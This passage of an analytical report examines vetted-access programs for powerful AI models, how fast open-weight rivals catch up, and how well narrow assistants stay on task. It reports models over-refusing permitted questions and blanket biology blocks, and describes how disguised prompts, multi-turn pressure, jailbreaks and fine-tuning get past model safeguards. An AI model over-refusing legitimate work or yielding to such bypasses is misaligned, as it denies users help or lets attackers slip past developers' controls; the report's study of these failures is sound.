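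The order replaced risk with nationality as the basis for access. Anthropic had previously chosen partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview during the shutdown, while ENISA lost access. In September, Anthropic was still offering the newest Mythos model only to US organizations. A European power company that Anthropic had invited in June might therefore have been unable to use that model three months later.

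An allowlist can evidently shrink overnight, at least while the provider runs the model on servers it can switch off. The reduction excluded ENISA and, for two weeks, also denied American defenders access to Mythos 5. It did not make the list any better at separating defenders from attackers.

### Finding flaws becomes a permitted use

In June, Anthropic divided the requests that Fable 5 blocked into groups. Some were plainly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Others, such as finding vulnerabilities, were ambiguous because they could serve attack or defense. Anthropic also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless, and regarded those blocks as false positives it had to accept to catch the other requests.

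Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, announced that the public could now use the new version to discover vulnerabilities. Penetration testing, which simulates an attack on a system to find its weaknesses, remained off limits, as did writing exploits. Anthropic presented the change as part of a 60% reduction in false positives.

In June, though, Anthropic had blocked searches for vulnerabilities on purpose and had not called this a false positive. By September, it had moved the same request from the ambiguous group to the permitted one.

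Half of Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April was that the model could find software flaws. Five months later, Anthropic let the public use a stronger model to find them, though it had published no condition for the change. This is the clearest erosion in the Mythos record. Customer demand seems to have been at least one cause, since Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

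The decision may still have been right. Weaker models could already find some of the same flaws, and developers need to find flaws to fix them. Exploits are also more directly useful to an attacker than a list of bugs. Anthropic could have made this case in June by saying, for instance, that it would open up vulnerability searches once three rival models could do them equally well.

### Restricting outputs instead of users

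A provider can also let many people benefit from a model without letting them use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Users who receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert, have much less opportunity to do so.

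Claude Security, a tool that scans software for flaws, began to work this way on August 21. Suppose a hospital wants to check its appointment system. An employee selects the code, and Mythos 5 scans it in the background. The hospital gets a list of flaws, each with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. If the employee wants to discuss a fix, they talk to whichever ordinary Claude model the hospital already uses, and they can't ask Mythos to write an exploit at any point.

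Anthropic can offer this to every Enterprise customer without judging their intentions as closely as a Glasswing partner's. It is also working with security companies to build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already have. The allowlist then covers many more users but very few tasks.

Limiting outputs to flaws and fixes protects much better against people who want exploits than against people who want to know where the flaws are. A list of flaws is dual-use even when it comes with fixes, and a patch shows an attacker where the unpatched version is vulnerable. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that customers own, but anyone can download an open-source project's code, and the product's announcement does not explain how Anthropic would recognize a customer who submits somebody else's. Customers also control the code the model reads, so they could try to hide instructions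 in it.

Anthropic has already begun to loosen the limit on outputs. In October, according to *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for its vetted-access program, security firms could offer clients only managed services, in which the firm's own staff ran the model and checked the results. Anthropic said it would eventually take applications for products that customers operated themselves, but not what would have to happen first. By early December it was accepting such products, provided that the customers could not direct the model or see its raw output, and that the work was defensive. It still did not accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

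### Three tiers open to applicants

As Anthropic described it in July, the Cyber Verification Program covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models and gave all approved applicants the same level of access. Since October 6, it has also covered Mythos models and has had three tiers of access. The December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
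|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier without a new review for current models. A freelance bug bounty researcher can now apply with an ordinary paid subscription, a government identity document and possibly a live selfie. In April, such a researcher could have used Mythos only if one of the chosen organizations employed them.

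The freelancer has less access than a Glasswing partner because the Defense tier does not permit writing attack tools. Every tier also forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference. Anthropic has therefore loosened its limits on who gets access far more than its limits on what the new users may do.

To qualify for the higher tiers, a penetration testing firm needs something like a recognized accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Applicants for the Red Team tier must also declare that they run background checks and restrict which devices their staff can use. These declarations offer weaker protection than accreditations because applicants vouch for themselves.

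Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capability on or use it for something else. It reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government.

Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target in December because of high demand. According to Rasmussen's theory of drift, reviewers in this position will gradually check less, and a two-day target for the Defense tier adds to the pressure. There is no sign yet that this has happened, and Anthropic is making one requirement stricter. From December 15, Defense users must log in with a method that resists phishing and may no longer use API keys, which a thief can copy. But Anthropic's program pages do not list how many applicants it has rejected or how many members it has expelled for misuse, the figures that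 would reveal drift.

The October change counts as erosion under the planned-widening test. Anthropic said in June, and again in August, that it intended to give many more organizations Mythos-class abilities through this program, but the test requires a condition for widening, and a stated intention doesn't meet that requirement. This is a harsh classification for a program with published rules, identity checks and limits by tier.

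On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a separate set of Amazon data centers for government work. This step, by contrast, was not erosion, because it added a new place to run the model but still required teams to pass the same checks through the verification program.

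The price has also fallen, which widens access without changing the allowlist. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) once a partner had used its free credits. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million, according to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, with a limited set of partners in February. On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers."

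Both companies later adopted tiered access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) explained what each tier unlocked, using the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a published flaw to check that a repair works. By default, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help. For a vetted user, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server. If that user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was giving to a smaller group, complies.

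OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The same is true of Anthropic's pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In both programs, the public already has access to a model with most of the restricted skill, limited only by refusals and filters. A successful jailbreak could therefore give an outsider much of what vetting is supposed to reserve for members. With Mythos Preview in April, an outsider first had to gain access to the model itself.

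OpenAI wrote that it expected access to broaden as identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse improved. It did not say how much these safeguards had to improve, so any expansion on these terms would fail the planned-widening test, as Anthropic's expansion did in October.

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

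### The argument over who gets access

The companies argue for widening access because the flaws already exist, and attackers will eventually find them if defenders don't. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best tools. A list of 200 leaves nearly all of them unprotected when comparable models arrive.

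The early results support part of this case. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Some members of Anthropic's early program together reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one analyst had reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, a job that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

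Anthropic identified checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck, rather than finding them. If a small team of volunteers already has 400 unrepaired bugs, another scanner mostly makes the list longer and gives anyone who steals it more flaws to exploit. This favors tools that deliver tested patches over those that only find flaws, and weakens the argument for rushing to give everyone direct access.

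Critics disagree about what is wrong with the programs. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access. CrowdStrike, for example, was a Glasswing launch partner, so any smaller rival outside the program had to compete without the model. This is an argument for a wider list, or at least for having someone else run it. Anthropic partly conceded the point in April, when it suggested that an independent body might be the ideal place for such work in the medium term.

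Opening applications to all qualified firms addresses the complaint about favoritism but strengthens Lindner's objection, because admitting every competitor creates many more chances for a leak. Output limits ease this conflict a little, since a small firm's customers can benefit from Mythos without getting access to it.

Other skeptics doubt that the models are dangerous enough to justify restriction. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing," although OpenAI had announced its own restricted hacking model a week earlier. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the June launch, reported similar suspicions but judged the split between public and restricted models reasonable. Some security experts told Axios that many flaws found by AI are neither new nor easy to exploit. If they are right, loosening the list does little harm, and keeping it strict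 in April protected less than Anthropic implied. The 271 repairs to Firefox suggest that the ability was real, but they don't show how much harm attackers would have done with it.

### Biology: a broad block and a slower opening

Anthropic was more cautious with biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that Fable 5 would pass biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

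On August 7 Anthropic replaced the classifier, and in the company's tests Fable 5 routed biology questions to another model about 85% less often. People could now use it to interpret lab results or explain symptoms. It still declined work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which kept it from being used in professional research.

The August update is not erosion, because it corrected a filter that caught too much and left the intended scope unchanged. Anthropic had never treated a question about a blood test as dual-use, and the subjects it did consider dual-use stayed blocked. Anthropic also described September's cybersecurity change as a reduction in false positives, but that description fits only the August update.

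Professional biologists have to go through a separate list. On August 27, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences access program it was setting up with the US government. Participants get a version of Mythos with looser biology safeguards and the cyber safeguards still on, so a drug researcher can use it to design proteins but not to break into a network. In September, Anthropic said it planned to expand the program to the wider life sciences community, but it gave no condition for the expansion.

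Anthropic grades access by risk within a single model. Carter's framework, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, published in January 2026, similarly grades access across separate biological tools. Anyone can ask Anthropic's model about cell division, but only people Anthropic has vetted can get help with work on viruses. A specialized tool that predicts the shape of proteins can be rated once, but a general model's risk depends on the request, so Anthropic has to rate each one as it arrives. This is difficult because a researcher making a live vaccine must grow the same pathogen as someone making a weapon.

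OpenAI sells a separate life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, which it opened to US enterprises on April 16 and to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. The country restriction lasted 148 days, but each organization still needs OpenAI's approval. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States.

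## Time measurements: how soon rivals match a restricted capability

Even if an allowlist's owner never loosens it and nobody breaches it, it works only until another developer releases an equally capable model to everyone. Researchers have tried to measure how long that takes.

### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. At launch, scientists could use it only through a website, which limited the number of predictions and offered only a fixed list of small molecules. They could not model a protein together with a potential new drug or use the results commercially.

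DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 mainly for commercial reasons. Its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs, and DeepMind said that the website balanced access for research against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* article that Human Progress quotes. Scientists objected that withholding the code made the work hard to reproduce. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within half a year, and released it that November. Anyone could then download it for noncommercial use, but the weights were available only to academics who requested them.

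An unrestricted substitute, Boltz-1, appeared the same month. According to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, a team of PhD students at MIT built it in four months. It matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy and was free for companies to use. The team needed far more computing power than a university laboratory usually has, and got help from the US Department of Energy and later a drug discovery company. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also released a similar model, Protenix.

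*AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* is a free download of seven substitutes for AlphaFold 3, including Protenix-v2 and Boltz-2, all under licenses that allow commercial use. In a quick check on one small protein, Boltz-2 came slightly closer to the measured structure than AlphaFold 3 did, and the other six did worse. The package leaves out AlphaFold 3's own weights because Google DeepMind still requires people to request them. A drug company that DeepMind excludes can download a substitute the same day.

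This case probably makes replacement look faster than it would be for a dangerous capability, because the restriction was mainly commercial. Scientists have no reason to respect a rule they think protects a company's profits, but some might have held back if DeepMind had been worried about weapons. DeepMind's refusal to give drug companies access also gave the MIT team a reason to build Boltz-1. Finally, a few students with borrowed computers could train a protein model, but a leading language model costs far more to train, so fewer groups can copy one.

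### How far behind open-weight models are

For language models, researchers usually measure how long open-weight models, which no allowlist can restrict, take to match the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of combined tests to when the open-weight model's weights were published. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates an average lag on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *How far behind are open models?* compares results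 on 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

Two groups have measured hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking tests compiled by Epoch AI.

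| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, selected releases from 2024 to 2026 | General ability | 2 to 6 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
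| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking tests combined | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates come from public tests and may be too low. Developers can train on public questions or tune a model to do well on them, so an open-weight model may look closer to the best closed models than it is. If the private tests are more accurate, allowlists last nearly twice as long as the public tests suggest.

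The lag also depends on which ability is measured. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when NIST tested whether it could write exploits that let an attacker run any code on a target, it failed all 41 times, while the most cyber-capable models succeeded 20 times on average. Someone relying on the general index would therefore have concluded too early that an allowlist for hacking capabilities was obsolete.

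Hacking ability can also lag less than general ability. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's general ability matched that of a closed model from six months earlier, while its hacking ability matched that of one from four months earlier.

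A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the open-weight model can do tasks of about 7 hours. Both can carry out an attack that takes 5 hours, so an allowlist that restricts only the closed model has no effect on that attack.

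Raschka's figures count only closed models that the public could use, so they leave out restricted models. On December 3, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. If Mythos Preview would have scored as well in April, Ergo was 240 days behind the first closed model at that level, and this longer period is the one that matters to the owner of an allowlist.

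The toy model's invented 4% monthly chance of replacement now looks much too low for AI models. At that rate, a list would have a 75% chance of going seven months without an equivalent, but most of these estimates have one appearing within that time. The chance also shouldn't be constant, because rivals need time to catch up. Replacement is unlikely in the first weeks and very likely by the end of the year.

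### Biology

Nobody seems to have measured the lag in biology as carefully. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, puts closed models only around four months ahead, but does not explain where the figure comes from or whether it applies to biology in particular.

SecureBio has much better evidence on safeguards. Its BioTIER test has 542 prompts written by 15 experts. Of these, 249 are requests for information that models should give nobody, and 144 are harmless. The other 149 concern dual-use research, which SecureBio thinks models should discuss only with verified researchers. A vetted access program for biologists would reserve the same kind of material for its members.

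SecureBio tested 52 models, and the most cautious refused almost all of the prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half, so someone turned away by Anthropic's or OpenAI's biology program could take the same questions to an open-weight model and get answers to most of them. SecureBio scored only whether a model refused, so those answers might be wrong or useless, and the results don't show that open-weight models are equally capable.

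Closed models' refusal rates also change. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing its paper, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30%, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse less often. SecureBio noticed this only because it ran the test repeatedly.

### Anthropic's forecast

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. The first such models arrived before that period began on December 2, though it is still early to judge the whole forecast.

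OpenAI arguably matched Mythos Preview before Anthropic made the forecast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions skeptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5, released on April 23, was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. But OpenAI also reserved the riskiest uses for vetted users, so the release gave defenders another supplier without giving everyone the capability.

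Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to full replacement. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced it on August 14 but withheld the weights for two weeks, giving access only to selected security partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and alter them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The end of Z.ai's allowlist passes the test for planned widening, but only because Z.ai had set a very easy condition, which was that the two weeks of testing were over.

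Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in September 2026 that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

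GLM-5.3 looks weaker on other tests. The security firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading closed models. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws, scoring 84.5%, but the comparison may overstate its relative ability because Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker Claude model.

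Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer match, even though Moonshot tried to limit its hacking ability. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3. The filtering lowered the score by about a tenth, far less than the gain since K3. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. A rival can therefore release a substitute for a restricted model even when it tries to limit the restricted capability.

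AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the older ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9, so it took 148 days for Kimi, an open-weight model, to reach comparable performance. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

By early December, at least three other companies had models that matched Mythos Preview on at least one serious hacking test, and anyone could download two of those models. DeepSeek may be a fourth, since its open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Whether that counts as "many" is debatable, but Anthropic's time estimate was, if anything, too long. GLM-5.3's weights were due 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 87 days after the forecast.

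### Clauses that anticipate a rival's release

Some AI companies decided in advance how they might respond to this situation. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase it. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

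Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year made some of its protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

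The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard can stop serving its purpose. If criminals can download a model that writes exploits, refusing an equally good one to a hospital's security contractor mostly hurts the hospital. The contractor may then switch to the downloadable model, which has no monitoring. A clause written in advance also requires the company to explain why it is loosening a rule, in more detail than OpenAI had to when it opened its API.

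The first argument against such clauses is that it is hard to judge whether a rival's model is equivalent. In August, a company eager to relax its rules could have cited GLM-5.3's 84.5% result, and by late October a cautious company could have cited the ten attacks the model never completed. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI decides which test counts, and it earns money if it judges the rival's model equivalent.

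Running a free model also costs money. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so users need to buy or rent expensive hardware. Suppose 1,000 criminals want help with hacking, and 300 of them can run an open-weight model or find someone to run it for them. A closed provider that drops its safeguards because the capability is "already available" would offer it to the other 700.

Clauses like these can also trigger each other. If one company relaxes its rules because of an open-weight release, a second can cite the first, and both end up with looser rules than either would have chosen alone. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival slows this down, but weak safeguards can satisfy that promise when the rival model's safeguards fail most of the time.

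A company can also respond to a rival without invoking any clause. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which lets the public search for software flaws, on September 1, by Raschka's count. GLM-5.3's weights had been due four days earlier, but Anthropic must have started preparing its new safeguards before then, so the timing is weak evidence of pressure from rivals.

If a developer widens its allowlist under a clause with a clear published trigger, the change can count as planned, but by then the rival's release will already have eroded the list.

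### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. The first members of Project Glasswing had a little under five months if GLM-5.3 counts as equivalent, and about seven if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. The 150 organizations Anthropic announced in June had less than three months before GLM-5.3, and a security firm that joined in October had none. A provider that widens a temporary list slowly therefore gives each new group a shorter head start.

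Finding a flaw early helps only if the repair reaches users in time. Suppose a water company joins in June, finds a flaw on July 1 and has a patch ready on August 15, but its sites take three months to install it. They remain exposed until mid-November, long after GLM-5.3 came out. The patch can also help attackers in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users to attack six recent releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 in computing costs.

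A temporary allowlist gives governments some time to secure their systems, but they would be unwise to rely on it for more than a few months. Some critics go further and conclude that restriction is pointless. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to secure their systems for a world in which everyone has them. That is good advice for the long run, but governments need time to carry it out.

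A head start may end without disaster. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. This is only mildly reassuring, because a criminal who runs a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

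## Tests and usage data: whether narrow assistants and agents stay within their task

An allowlist of tasks can fail even when no rival is involved, because the restricted model may do unlisted work when asked. Researchers have tested this on ordinary business assistants. A bank, for example, wants its assistant to explain how to replace a lost card but does not want to pay for it to do customers' homework.

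Companies usually build a narrow assistant by giving a general model a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt describes the assistant's job, lists permitted and forbidden tasks, and often supplies a stock reply for everything else.

These instructions do not remove any of the model's abilities. The bank's assistant can still explain organic chemistry, so it has to judge whether each request is about banking, based on wording the user chooses. A menu of five buttons on the bank's website would require no such judgment, but it couldn't help customers whose problems fit none of the buttons, which is why the bank wanted a model.

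The bank can also restrict the assistant's tools. If the software around the model can look up balances and order cards but cannot transfer money, a customer who talks the assistant into agreeing to a transfer still won't get one. Restricting tools doesn't limit what the assistant can talk about, though.

### OffTopicEval

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to the job a system prompt gives them. They turned each of 20 open-weight models into 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a human resources helper. The prompts listed what each assistant should and should not do, told it to refuse off-topic questions, and gave examples of good refusals.

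Each assistant received 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 that did not, in each of three languages (English, Chinese and Hindi). The off-topic questions came from a well-known collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the assistants got each one in a plain version and a disguised version. Another model wrote the disguised versions, making each question look like part of the assistant's work without changing the underlying problem. For instance, a scheduling assistant might get a plain probability problem and then the same problem as a story about missed appointments.

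The table gives the English results for some of the models, including closed ones that Lei and colleagues tested separately. The numbers after the open-weight models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Permitted questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
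| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
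| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

Across the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison, assistants failed to refuse about 30% of plain off-topic questions and 74% of disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives averages of 12% and 71%, but these cover only three of the larger models, and the 71 is the percentage-point increase in their failure rate when questions were disguised, from 12% to 83%.

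The score combines two things a company wants from an assistant, which are that it answers permitted questions and refuses the others. If A is the percentage of permitted questions it answers, and R is the average of its two refusal rates, the score is their harmonic mean:

Score = (2 × A × R) / (A + R)

For Qwen-3 (235B), R is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2, or 64.01, and the score is (2 × 99.05 × 64.01) / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77. The harmonic mean penalizes an assistant that does well on only one of the two measures. An assistant that refuses everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

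An assistant can still score fairly well while answering disguised off-topic questions. One that answered every permitted question, refused every plain off-topic question and answered every disguised one would get 67. Qwen-3 scored 77.77, even though it answered about seven in ten disguised questions.

Mistral has the best score among these open-weight models partly because it refuses a lot. It refused 27% of the English questions it should have answered, and about half of the Hindi ones. A company that deployed it would soon get complaints from customers it had wrongly refused, and would have a good reason to loosen the instructions.

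A model that has answered one disguised question can also become more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues first gave the human resources helper a disguised question that they knew the model would answer, then tested it again in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral's fell from 93% to 29%. On plain questions, Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to 53%, while Mistral's and Gemma-3's hardly changed. A test that starts a new conversation for every question will therefore miss some of the answers a persistent user can get.

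These results are better evidence about allowlists than about safety in general. A written list of tasks did little to restrict most of these models once someone tried to get around it. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that can't recognize an obviously off-topic question can't be trusted with subtler rules, but developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests and don't usually train them to refuse harmless exam questions.

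### Reminders and stronger models

Lei and colleagues tried two fixes that require no further training. One adds a reminder after the user's message to follow the system prompt. The other is an instruction to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, which makes a disguised question easier to recognize.

The reminder worked well for some models. It raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95, and the model still answered 98% of permitted questions. The smaller Qwen-3 (30B) went from 65 to 92. But the same reminder made Gemma-3 refuse 63% of permitted questions in English, which lowered its score from 64 to 51. It also made Mistral refuse 81% of permitted questions in Hindi. A company would have to test a reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use.

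Choosing a better model helped more reliably. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 97 without a reminder, although GPT-5 answered more than a third of disguised questions. The developers' smaller models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused only 37% of disguised questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain ones. A company that picks a small model to save money may therefore give up much of the protection. Even a high score doesn't mean a model will refuse every off-topic question, since Lei and colleagues got leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further.

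All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist some related attacks almost perfectly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of user attempts to override instructions from OpenAI or the product's developer. However, OpenAI ran this test with the same kind of automated attacker it uses in training. Resisting an override is also easier to define than staying on topic. Telling a bank's assistant to ignore its rules openly challenges them, whereas a chemistry question phrased as a banking question appears to follow them.

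Software outside the model can enforce a limit without relying on the model's judgment. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 580 tasks in areas such as customer service, email and finance, and compared extra safety instructions with software that inspected each tool call before it ran. The software did better for all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and corrected about a fifth of failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%. This supports limits built into a product only indirectly, because the stronger models mostly failed by skipping a step they should have taken, not by doing unlisted work. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the platforms in the test.

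### The price of a jailbreak

If a bank's assistant helps with homework, the bank loses a little money. The refusals that keep the public from using a restricted hacking or biology capability matter far more, and both attackers and defenders put far more effort into them.

AISI has tested these safeguards by having experts look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how much harder this had become in the best case. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in one system's biology safeguards, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to get past those of another system released six months later.

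That is about a fortyfold increase, but it compares only two systems. AISI found that some very recent systems still gave way to simple, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The amount of work a developer put into its defenses mattered much more.

Developers have put most of that work into biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and put open-weight models at 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An attacker with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning and may not need a clever prompt.

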